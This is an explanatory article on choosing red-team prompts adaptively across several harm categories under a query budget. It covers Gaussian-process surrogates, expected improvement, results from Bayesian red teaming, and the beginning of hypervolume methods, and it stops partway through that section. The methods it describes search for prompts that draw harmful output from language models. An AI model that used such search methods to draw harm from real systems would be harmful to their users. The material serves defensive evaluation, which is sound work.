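# Choosing red-team tests adaptively across several kinds of harm under a fixed budget

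## What does it mean to choose red-team tests adaptively?

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, this mostly means writing inputs (prompts) that might draw out harmful responses, sending them to the model and judging its replies. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term as early as the 1960s for exercises that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union.

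A red team can't try every prompt, so it has to choose. Testing is adaptive, or sequential, when the team chooses each test or batch of tests based on the results so far. Testers tend to do this by instinct, asking again about a topic that produced a bad answer. In the stricter sense, adaptive selection replaces instinct with a selection criterion, a formula that ranks untried prompts by how useful they would be to test.

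In early red-teaming of language models, people chose tests largely by hunch. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks on topics they chose themselves. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few reused the same template repeatedly because their pay depended on how many tasks they completed. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises from this period. Some had a single round, while others used early results to decide which risks to investigate next. When time was short, some testers kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. This is also a form of adaptation, but it can leave whole kinds of harm untested, as could a formula that rewarded only the number of failures.

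### The testing loop

The target model is the model under test, and the team sees only its responses. The team starts with a pool, which is a list of candidate prompts, and a testing budget, which is a fixed number of queries or their cost in money or rater time. Then the loop runs as follows:

1. The team chooses a prompt from the pool.
2. It sends the prompt to the target model and records the response.
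3. A judge, either a person or a program, gives the response a severity score in each harm category, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst).
4. The team revises its predictions for the prompts it has not tried, usually with a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of the scores.
5. It chooses again, and stops when the budget runs out.

A harm category is one kind of harmful output, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Each category has its own score, so Step 3 produces several scores per response. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) sets up the problem this way with six categories, and requires the final set of prompts to expose weaknesses in all of them.

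Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and a response counts as a failure if it scores at least 0.5 in either. The team has spent four queries:

| Prompt | Severity in A | Severity in B | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes, in A |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, in both |
| P3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Yes, in B |
| P4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |

P2 fails in both categories because a score at the threshold counts as a failure. Averaging the two scores would hide some failures, which is a reason to keep the categories separate. P1 and P3 would each average 0.45 and pass, even though they have the highest scores in the table. Only P2, which is borderline in both categories, would still fail.

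The closest published example of the loop deals with one kind of harm at a time. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, searched pools of 63,000 to a million prompts with budgets of 5,000 to 20,000 queries. They first tested a random sample and fitted a surrogate to the results. They then chose successive batches by expected improvement (roughly, how far above a reference score a prompt is likely to land), with a penalty for prompts that resembled earlier failures. A classifier provided the scores. They ran separate searches for toxicity and profanity when testing the language model GPT-3.

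### Fixed lists and random draws

The main alternative is a fixed list of prompts, all chosen before testing begins. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large one from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 12,000 official prompts, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories. Every model is tested on the same prompts and graded on its percentage of unsafe responses, so a buyer can compare two models directly. But the next prompt on the list stays the same even if thirty prompts about one hazard have drawn out unsafe responses. Ghosh and colleagues concede that an expert who adapted attacks to a particular model would find a substantially higher rate of unsafe responses.

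Drawing prompts at random from the pool is simpler still, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the pool as a whole produces failures. But when failures are rare, most random queries find none, a point that Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) make about testing cars, aircraft and other machines under software control in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Lee and colleagues compared random sampling with adaptive selection on the chatbot BlenderBot-3B, using a pool of a million machine-written prompts and 20,000 queries each. Random sampling found failures in 0.8% of queries (about 160) and adaptive selection in 10.3% (about 2,060). BlenderBot-3B is small and old, so the rates themselves can't be used to estimate failure rates for current models.

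The comparison with random sampling also flatters adaptive selection. The same experiments included a method that learns nothing as it goes: it scores the wording of every prompt in the pool for offensiveness and sends the 20,000 most offensive. On the million-prompt pool this static ranking reached 7.8%. An adaptive method with access to the same wording scores reached 12.4%, which is a real gain but nothing like thirteenfold. On a pool of adversarial dialogue the two were practically level, at 57.2% and 57.5%. So a good part of what looks like learning from results was available beforehand to anyone who read the prompts. (The largest gains in the paper came from a variant that also rewords prompts, which goes beyond choosing from a pool.)

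How much the feedback adds probably depends on the pool of attacks, and using feedback also takes resources. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) frames the problem as choosing which attack to try next from a fixed library, given a limited number of attempts and counting the resources used by the scheduling itself.

### Why the budget binds

*RedTopic* (2025) defines practical red teaming as the ability to uncover diverse weaknesses within a limited probing budget, and lists query limits, time and restrictions on access among the causes of the limit. For short text exchanges, even a small budget can cover many tests. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how emotional framing affects models' decisions, reports 16,564 calls to eight models for a total of 5.35 dollars, with median waits of one to just over three seconds. At that average price, a team could send all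 one million prompts in the pool above for about 320 dollars. If an automatic judge is good enough and costs about as little, the team has little need to choose among the prompts.

Choosing tests carefully matters much more when each test is a long task. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models translate advanced mathematics into a formal language, reports a cost of 125,606 dollars for 3,069 runs, or about 41 dollars a run. Long tasks also take time. OpenAI simulated waiting times on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, and estimated about 40 minutes a task for its GPT-6 Astra model and about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not red-team tests, but a team that wants to know whether a model misbehaves during long tasks has to pay for similar runs. At 41 dollars each, a thousand runs would cost 41,000 dollars, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that evaluation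 bills in the thousands already strain small academic groups.

Slow responses are a particular problem for adaptive testing. A team with a fixed list can run all its tests at once, but a strictly sequential team has to wait for each result before choosing the next test, and a thousand 40-minute tasks in a row take about four weeks. Teams usually compromise by running tests in batches, which means choosing every test in a batch without knowing the results of the others.

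Human judgement is the other scarce resource. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) paid most of their workers between 7.50 and 9.50 dollars for five conversations, and call fully manual red teaming expensive and possibly slow. Ghosh and colleagues say that human rating of every response does not scale, so they use a group of models as judge and have people check a small share of the verdicts. Rating can also strain the people who do it. Red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described a psychological toll from labelling violent or disturbing output, and said their employers gave this little recognition. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares the work to content moderation, where repeated exposure has well-documented effects on mental health. Ganguli and colleagues' workers mostly reported enjoying the task, but they had explicit warnings and could avoid topics they found upsetting.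 Using an automatic judge avoids most of this strain, but the judge makes its own errors.

### One prompt, several responses

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same model can therefore fail a prompt on one run and pass it on the next. Ganguli's team used this randomness by showing its workers two responses at every turn, which gave them two chances to catch a bad one.

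In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured the effect on four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters). He sent each of 876 harmful prompts to each model 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most probable word, the label changed for 5–12% of them. Some of that variation comes from inconsistent labelling by the judge, and some probably comes from rounding in the hardware.

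A severity score in the testing loop is therefore one draw from a distribution. P2 scored 0.5 in both categories, but a second query might give 0.4 and turn a failure into a pass. The team has to decide whether it cares about a prompt's average score, its worst score or the share of its responses that fail, and it may have to repeat some tests to measure it. Each repeat uses a query that could have gone to a new prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Larsen tested, a single response agreed with the verdict from all the samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Instability also varied widely across harms, affecting 89% of the 112 copyright prompts and none of the 15 on self-harm, though he sorted the prompts by keyword and the self-harm group is tiny. If that pattern holds elsewhere, running the same number of repeats in every category would be a poor use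 of the budget.

### Four aims

"Find the failures" can mean at least four things, and a good next test for one may be useless for another. Let $s_A(x)$ and $s_B(x)$ be the severity of prompt $x$ in the two categories. For simplicity, we treat these scores as stable.

A team may want to find the worst case in each category, meaning the prompts with the largest $s_A(x)$ and the largest $s_B(x)$. So far these are P1 at 0.8 and P3 at 0.7. The criterion should favour prompts that might exceed either score, and a close variant of P1 is a good candidate. P2 has neither of the highest scores, so it doesn't affect this criterion, even though it belongs to the Pareto front, the set of tested prompts for which no other tested prompt scores at least as high in every category and higher in at least one.

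If the aim is to find many different failures, a close variant of P1 is nearly worthless. Lee and colleagues seek as many failures as possible from a given number of queries, subject to a limit on how similar the failing prompts are in wording. *RedTopic* measures diversity by topic instead, because differently worded prompts can all fall within one narrow subject. The choice of measure can change which test to run next.

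Mapping is a different job again. The failure region is the set of all prompts that produce failures,

$$F = \{x : s_A(x) \ge 0.5 \ \text{or} \ s_B(x) \ge 0.5\},$$

and the team wants to know where it begins and ends. P4 now matters as much as the failures do, because it marks a place outside the region. The most informative next test is likely to be a prompt somewhere between P4 and P2, where the predictions leave it open on which side of the threshold the response will fall.

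Finally, the team may want to estimate how often the model fails. That requires something the other aims do without, a probability $p(x)$ that each prompt turns up in use:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x \in F} p(x).$$

Three of the four prompts in the table failed, but reporting a 75% failure rate would be a mistake because the prompts were not drawn from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on its own deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, the card gives results by number of attempts, and the model passes at $n$ attempts only if it withstands all $n$. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the budget. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but 100 attempts only about 37% of the time.

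Engineers who test physical systems make similar distinctions. Corso and colleagues set separate objectives for finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that a method which estimates the probability well will find failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely one. That seems right, but the most likely failure need not be the most severe, and a method that weights prompts by $p(x)$ tends to spend few queries on a rare prompt, even one with a score near 1. Methods built to find a failure are also a poor substitute for methods that estimate the probability. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), they tend to converge on a single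 failure and leave the rest of the failure region unexplored.

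## How does expected improvement choose the next test for one kind of harm?

Expected improvement comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest value of an unknown function in few evaluations. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the criterion to a 1975 paper by Močkus and credits its popularity to a 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues. When a team tests for one harm category, the unknown function is $f(x)$, the severity of the target model's response to prompt $x$. Its highest value is the severity of the worst response that any prompt in the pool can produce. The criterion therefore suits a search for the worst case, but a team that wants to find many failures has to adjust it.

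To calculate expected improvement for an untested prompt, the team needs a predicted score and an estimate of how far off that prediction might be. A surrogate model provides both, but it takes numbers as input, so the team first has to convert its prompts into numbers.

### Prompts as points

The usual surrogate needs a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. The team therefore uses sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and the network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The team treats each list as the coordinates of a point and measures distances between points. Counting shared words would work less well, because it would put "How do I kill a Python process?" very close to "How do I kill a python?" and far from "My script hangs, how can I stop it?". The embedding network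 is separate from the target model, so the team can embed a million prompts without querying the target.

This helps only if prompts with similar meanings also get similar severity scores, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes prompts that produced no failure in five tries and predicts which of them will fail when sampled more times. The top 10% of prompts, ranked by a combination of embeddings and text scores, contained 25.4% of these hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model. A random 10% of prompts would contain about 10% of them, so the ranking did better than chance, but most of the hidden failures were still outside the top 10%.

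*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings for a different purpose, estimating a model's average error from very few tests. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of each of nine benchmarks. A surrogate built on raw embeddings gave a worse estimate than random sampling on seven of the nine. In a second set-up, which started from a constant guess instead of other models' averages, the same embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine. With so few tests, much of that difference may be luck. Priors learned from other models' results were much more reliable than embeddings.

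### A mean and a variance for every prompt

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores of all the prompts as correlated normal variables. Before any testing, every score has the same mean $\mu_0$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between the scores of any two prompts, and it shrinks as the prompts get further apart. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

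where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $\ell$ is the length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Suppose the team has tested $n$ prompts and put their scores in a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances among the tested prompts, $\mathbf{k}_x$ the vector of covariances between an untested prompt $x$ and each tested one, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise in a single score. The prediction for $x$ is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

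$$m(x) = \mu_0 + \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mu_0\mathbf{1}),$$

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^{\top}(K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The mean is the prior guess plus a correction for each tested prompt, based on how far that prompt's score was from the guess. Nearby prompts get more weight, and the matrix inverse keeps ten paraphrases of one prompt from counting as ten independent pieces of evidence. The variance is its prior value minus the uncertainty the tests have removed.

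The second formula doesn't include the scores $\mathbf{y}$, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the uncertainty $s$ depends only on where the team has tested. If the team tests ten paraphrases, $s$ for their neighbours is the same whether the scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 or are all 0.5.

The length scale controls how much one test result changes the prediction for a nearby prompt. In an example with a prior mean of 0.3, a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and no noise, the only tested prompt, P1, scored 0.8, and an untested prompt lies 0.5 away from it. The formulas then reduce to $m = \mu_0 + \rho(y-\mu_0)$ and $s = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. If the length scale is 1, the correlation is 0.88 and the prediction is 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the untested prompt is a probable failure. If the length scale is 0.25, the correlation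 is only 0.14 and the prediction stays close to the prior, at 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

Teams normally fit the length scale to the data. They can choose the value that makes the observed scores most probable, or they can also penalise values that seem unreasonable in advance, which Frazier recommends when the first method produces functions that vary too quickly. With either method, using the kernel means assuming that nearby tests have similar scores, which is wrong wherever severity jumps.

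Text also falls well outside the conditions that Frazier lists for Bayesian optimisation: a continuous function, at most about 20 dimensions and usually a few hundred evaluations. In a continuous space with hundreds of dimensions, even finding the point with the highest expected improvement is hard. A fixed pool removes this difficulty because the team can compute expected improvement for every prompt and rank them. The surrogate still has to learn from sparse data which of the hundreds of dimensions matter.

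### Deriving expected improvement

Frazier motivates expected improvement with a thought experiment in which the team has one query left and will report only the most severe response it has found. Let $r$, the reference score, be the highest score so far. If the last prompt scores $f$, the team gains $f-r$ when that is positive and nothing otherwise. The team doesn't know $f$ before it sends the prompt, but it has a normal distribution for $f$, so it can compute the average gain for each prompt and choose the one with the largest.

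Write the unknown score as $f = m + sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$, and let $z = (m-r)/s$. The gain is positive exactly when $Z > -z$, so

$$\text{EI} = \int_{-z}^{\infty} (m - r + st)\,\varphi(t)\,dt = (m-r)\int_{-z}^{\infty}\varphi(t)\,dt + s\int_{-z}^{\infty} t\,\varphi(t)\,dt.$$

The first integral is the probability that $Z$ exceeds $-z$, which by symmetry is $\Phi(z)$. For the second, the derivative of $\varphi(t)$ is $-t\varphi(t)$, so the integral equals $\varphi(-z) = \varphi(z)$. This gives

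$$\text{EI} = (m-r)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\varphi(z) = s\,\bigl[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\bigr].$$

Expected improvement rises with both $m$ and $s$. A prompt can therefore rank highly because the surrogate predicts a severe response, or because its prediction is so uncertain that a severe response remains possible.

(Anyone who implements this from Frazier's tutorial should be careful, because the closed form printed there is wrong whenever $m$ exceeds $r$. Its last term should use $\Phi(-|m-r|/s)$. *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) has a correct line-by-line derivation, written for minimisation, so the signs have to be flipped.)

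### How the reference score changes the choice

Suppose the highest score so far in category A is 0.8, from P1, and the team is choosing between two untested prompts, U and V. U resembles several earlier failures, so its predicted score is high and fairly certain. V is unlike anything the team has tried.

| Candidate | Mean $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Probability of failure (score at least 0.5) | EI with $r = 0.8$ | EI with $r = 0.5$ |
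|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.008 | 0.201 |
| V | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.033 | 0.115 |

With the reference at 0.8, the team sends V, even though U is almost certain to fail and V probably won't. Both means are one standard deviation below the reference, so $z = -1$ for each and each has a 16% chance of beating 0.8. But V's standard deviation is four times as large, so when V beats the reference, it does so by four times as much on average. This choice is sensible for a team that wants the worst case, because U would most likely produce another response of about 0.7, less severe than one the team already has.

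The normal distribution slightly overstates V's expected improvement because it allows scores above 1, which the judge can't give. About a third of that improvement comes from these impossible scores. Counting each of them as 1 lowers V's expected improvement to 0.022, which is still well above U's.

A team that wants many failures should lower the reference to the failure threshold of 0.5. The criterion then measures how far a prompt is likely to go past the threshold, regardless of how severe the earlier failures were. U now scores 0.201 against V's 0.115, and the order reverses. (With the misprinted formula, U would get about 0.010 and the team would wrongly send V.)

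Even when measured from the failure threshold of 0.5, expected improvement can rank prompts differently from probability of failure. A third candidate with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 0.93 probability of failure, slightly lower than U's, but it is tested first because its expected improvement is higher, at 0.306. A team that counts all failures equally would do better to rank prompts by probability of failure, at least for the next query.

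The derivation of expected improvement assumes that only one test remains. Frazier points out that expected improvement is optimal in that case but may not be when more tests will follow, because a test can also be useful for what the team learns from it about other prompts. In principle, a team could plan all its remaining tests together, but this would take far too much computation in practice.

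Random responses cause a different problem. Without noise, a prompt the team has already tested has no remaining uncertainty and can't beat the reference, so its expected improvement is zero and the team never repeats it. But if the target model answers differently each time, P1's 0.8 may be a lucky score from a prompt that averages 0.5. The reference is then too high, which makes every other prompt's expected improvement too low. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on Bayesian optimisation, notes that more sophisticated criteria outperform expected improvement when evaluations are noisy or the function has many separate peaks. Frazier describes one alternative, the knowledge gradient, which scores a test by how much it is expected to raise the highest predicted mean anywhere in the pool, so repeating a promising prompt can be worthwhile.

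### Bayesian red teaming

Bayesian red teaming, which Lee and colleagues presented in July 2023, is the fullest application of these ideas to generative models. They tested it on the chatbots BlenderBot-3B, GODEL-large and DialoGPT-large, two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, the text model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. These models are all old now, so the results are mostly useful as evidence about the search method.

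The team built some pools by having the language model Bloom write a million questions and OPT-66B write 500,000. It built the others by taking between 63,000 and 116,000 utterances from each of several existing dialogue datasets. Each search began with 50 random prompts, whose scores were used to train the first surrogate. The surrogate was a Gaussian process over sentence embeddings, with a separate length scale for each dimension, so that fitting could effectively ignore dimensions that didn't affect the score. All the chatbots except the two GPT-3.5 ones always produced their most probable response, which removed most of the noise.

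Lee and colleagues subtract their penalty for repetitive wording from the severity score:

$$L(u) = f(u) - \lambda\, g(u).$$

Here $g(u)$ measures how much the wording of prompt $u$ overlaps with that of the failures found so far, using Self-BLEU, which compares short word sequences. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team can compute $g$ from the text before sending any prompt, so only $f$ is unknown. The penalty therefore lowers each candidate's predicted mean by $\lambda g(u)$ and does not change its variance.

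The method adjusted the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, during the search. It multiplied $\lambda$ by 1.01 whenever the failures became more repetitive than a preset limit, and divided it by 1.01 when they were comfortably within the limit. In the dialogue experiments, the authors set the limit just below the repetitiveness of the baseline methods. Bayesian red teaming therefore produced more varied failures than the baselines largely because the search was steered to do so. The number of failures it found while meeting the limit is more informative.

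The reference score has an adjustment too. Lee and colleagues score responses from −1 to 1 and count anything above 0 as a failure. Their reference is

$$L^{+} = \max_i \bigl[\min(f(t_i),\,0) - \lambda\, g(t_i)\bigr],$$

where the $t_i$ are the prompts tested so far. The inner minimum caps every score at the failure threshold, so an extreme failure sets no higher a bar than a marginal one. This is the move from $r=0.8$ to $r=0.5$ in the example above, and without it the search would drift towards chasing record scores.

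The penalty can reverse the choice between U and V again. Suppose U loses 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale because its wording is so close to earlier failures, while V and the prompt that sets the reference lose only 0.05 each. The reference falls to 0.45, which is also U's penalised mean. U's expected improvement falls from 0.201 to 0.040 and V's stays at 0.115, so the team sends V.

### Batches and edited prompts

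A Gaussian process gets much slower as data accumulates, because the time needed to invert its covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of tests. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted it to at most 1,000 past tests at a time, chosen to be as far apart as possible. They also sent prompts in batches of ten.

The ten prompts with the highest expected improvement are often near-copies of one another, so the method picks a more varied batch of ten from the top 200. It starts with the best prompt, then repeatedly adds the prompt that most increases the determinant of the batch's predicted covariance matrix. For two prompts with equal variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$, this determinant is $s^4(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.9, the determinant is only 19% of that of an uncorrelated pair, so the method tends to avoid near-copies. Since the covariance doesn't depend on the scores, the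 method can fill the batch before any of the ten responses come back.

A second version of the method also edits prompts, replacing up to three words with plausible alternatives suggested by another language model. This creates far too many possible tests to score them all, so this version uses two Gaussian processes. One, the selector, predicts the highest score that any edited version of each original prompt in the pool could reach. The other, the editor, predicts the score of a particular edited text. The method uses the selector to pick a promising original, then uses the editor to try replacements one word at a time, keeping whichever gives the highest expected improvement. Only the final text goes to the target model, so the intermediate edits use no queries.

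### Results at 20,000 queries

The main experiment tested BlenderBot-3B with 20,000 queries from each of five pools. Bloom and OPT-66B are machine-written, ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues contain ordinary conversation, and Bot Adversarial Dialogue comes from people trying to provoke a chatbot. The figures are the percentage of queries that produced a failure according to an automatic classifier.

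| Method | Bloom | OPT-66B | ConvAI2 | Empathetic Dialogues | Bot Adversarial Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 25.2 |
| Static ranking by offensive wording | 7.8 | 41.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 57.2 |
| Bayesian selection | 10.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Bayesian selection with wording scores | 12.4 | 52.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 57.5 |
| Generation from examples | 7.4 | 33.4 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
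| Generation after fine-tuning | 12.0 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| Bayesian selection with editing | 39.1 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 65.2 |

Bayesian selection beat random sampling on every pool, by a factor of two to thirteen. Its rates on ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues were low mostly because those pools ran short of failures. Random sampling found failures in 1.1% of ConvAI2 queries, which implies that the pool of 116,000 contains only about 1,300. No method limited to that pool could have scored much above 6% over 20,000 queries, and Bayesian selection found roughly two thirds of the available failures. On Empathetic Dialogues it found about four fifths, but the budget covered nearly a third of that pool, so almost any sensible ranking would have done well, and the static ranking did. The million-prompt Bloom pool is a much better test of how well a method chooses when it can try only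 a small share of the prompts, because the budget covered 2% of it.

On the OPT-66B pool, however, learning from results alone reached only 11.4%, while sending the most offensively worded prompts reached 41.5%. It isn't clear why the surrogate did so badly. On the same pool, with GODEL-large as the target, Bayesian selection reached 40.8% and the static ranking 44.9%, so embeddings of these prompts can evidently support a good search. Perhaps the 50 random starting prompts included too few failures for the surrogate to learn from, since only about two would have been failures for BlenderBot-3B. But failures were even rarer in the Bloom pool, and the search worked there.

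The two language-model baselines write new prompts instead of choosing from a pool. One shows a language model five prompts, drawn with a strong preference for high-scoring ones, and has it continue the list. The other fine-tunes a language model on prompts that led to failures. Both needed the target model's responses to the entire pool before they started, which for Bloom took a million queries not counted in the 20,000. Even so, on the Bloom pool plain Bayesian selection beat the first and came close to the second. The editing version beat both by a wide margin on every pool. At least on the smaller pools, much of its advantage over plain selection probably comes from creating failures that the pool didn't contain.

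The GPT-3 experiments are the strongest evidence for learning from feedback. Lee and colleagues searched a published dataset of 100,000 prompts with recorded GPT-3 continuations and toxicity scores, using a budget of 10,000, instead of querying GPT-3 live. Random sampling found toxic continuations 34.1% of the time. The static ranking, which chose the most toxic prompts, did worse, at 24.0%. Bayesian selection reached 50.6%, and 59.1% when the surrogate also had the prompts' toxicity scores as an input. The prompts' wording helped predict the result, but not in the way a tester would have assumed, and a tester could learn this only from feedback. The results for profanity had the same pattern. A search using a hypervolume criterion would pursue both kinds of harm at once.

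These results provide little evidence about small budgets. Twenty thousand queries in batches of ten take about 2,000 rounds. That is practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds, and the computation for plain selection on ConvAI2 took three hours on one graphics card. With 40-minute agent tasks, the same number of rounds would take about eight weeks, even if all ten tasks in each batch ran at once. A team running such tasks would have time for perhaps a few hundred tests, and a success rate averaged over 20,000 queries doesn't show how quickly the surrogate becomes useful.

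### Did the search find failures or judge errors?

A search that maximises a classifier's score may find responses that the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same concern about automated red teaming in general, that a method can earn credit for finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target model.

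Lee and colleagues checked for overfitting to the classifier on ConvAI2 with BlenderBot-3B. They sampled 500 tests each from the editing version and the two generation methods, and three crowdworkers voted on each exchange. For the editing version, the classifier marked 224 of the 500 tests as offensive, and a majority of the crowdworkers agreed on 131 of these, or 58.5%. Agreement was lower for the generation methods, at 38.2% and 28.1%. They conclude that the overfitting was not severe.

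That conclusion seems a bit generous. Human raters rejected about four in ten of the reported failures. The comparison with the baselines is also less reassuring than it looks, because agreement tends to rise with the share of tests that really are offensive, even if the classifier's error rate stays the same. The raw human verdicts are better evidence. Crowdworkers judged 186 of the 500 edited tests offensive, including 55 that the classifier had missed. They judged 48 offensive for each of the generation methods, so the editing version still found nearly four times as many failures. The check didn't include the plain selection version, or any other pool or target model.

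### Work since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Bayesian red teaming (BRT) on current models, or a direct comparison of expected improvement with newer methods on those models. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses the abbreviation BRT, but for a different method that is based on tree search and does not use a Gaussian process over a pool.

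Other work still uses these components. *Chatter Attack* (2026) combines a Gaussian process with expected improvement to search for prompts that make a model waste computing resources. Huang and colleagues apply Gaussian processes to recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but look for failures with a criterion that targets the region above a threshold. Most newer red-teaming methods instead have a language model write the attacks, and many reward it for variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists rewards for novelty, searches that keep a varied collection of successful attacks, and rewards for differing from past attempts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which ran 10,000 trials against models including Llama-3.3-70B, still reports a trade-off involving diversity, as Lee and colleagues did when they introduced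 their penalty.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* provides the nearest recent evidence on whether feedback is useful. It orders a library of 30 known attacks using success rates from earlier tests. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this fixed order produced a success within five attempts for 99% of the harmful requests, so feedback could add almost nothing. Feedback became valuable when a new defence made the old success rates unreliable. Two of the paper's methods use feedback. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible success rate for each attack and tries the attacks with the highest draws first. The other method adjusts a language model's ranking of the attacks by their record so far. In both methods, a result changes the priority only of the attack that produced it, whereas a Gaussian process would also revise its predictions for similar attacks.

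## How is expected improvement extended to several kinds of harm?

Running a separate search for each kind of harm, as Lee and colleagues did for toxicity and profanity, wastes information when the judge scores every response in every category. But expected improvement measures progress beyond a single reference score, which doesn't exist when there are two categories. For example, a response that scores 0.4 in A and 0.9 in B is milder than P1 in A and much more severe in B. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on how the team compares pairs of scores.

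Engineers have the same problem when they want a car to be both light and safe, and they usually approach it with methods from multi-objective optimisation. Nearly all the methods and results below come from that field, and none of its benchmarks involved testing a language model for harm.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

One prompt dominates another if it scores at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. P2, at (0.5, 0.5), dominates P4, at (0.3, 0.3). P1, at (0.8, 0.1), doesn't dominate P4 because it scores lower in category B. No prompt dominates P1, P2 or P3, so these three form the Pareto front.

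Hypervolume turns the front into a single number. Put severity in A on one axis and severity in B on the other, then shade every pair of scores that some tested prompt equals or exceeds in both categories. Each prompt $y$ on the front $\mathcal{P}$ shades a rectangle $[r,y]$ between a reference point $r$ and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the size of the union:

$$\text{HV}(\mathcal{P}) = \lambda\Bigl(\bigcup_{y\in\mathcal{P}}[r,y]\Bigr).$$

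Here $\lambda$ stands for area with two categories and volume with three. The rectangles overlap, so adding their areas would count some of the space twice. Cutting the shaded region into vertical strips avoids this. With the reference point at (0, 0), the strips end at the A scores of P3, P2 and P1, and

$$\text{HV} = 0.2\times0.7 + 0.3\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.32.$$

Suppose the next response scores 0.6 in both categories. It dominates P2, so P2 drops off the front and the area becomes $0.2\times0.7 + 0.4\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.1 = 0.40$. The gain of 0.08 is the hypervolume improvement. A response that the front already dominates has a gain of zero. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2020) report in *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* that earlier work found that maximising hypervolume produces fronts with excellent coverage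 of the possible trade-offs.

### Averaging the gain

The team doesn't know a prompt's gain before testing it, but the surrogate gives a distribution for its scores. Expected hypervolume improvement (EHVI) is the average gain over that distribution:

$$\text{EHVI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{HV}(\mathcal{P}\cup\{s(x)\}) - \text{HV}(\mathcal{P})\bigr],$$

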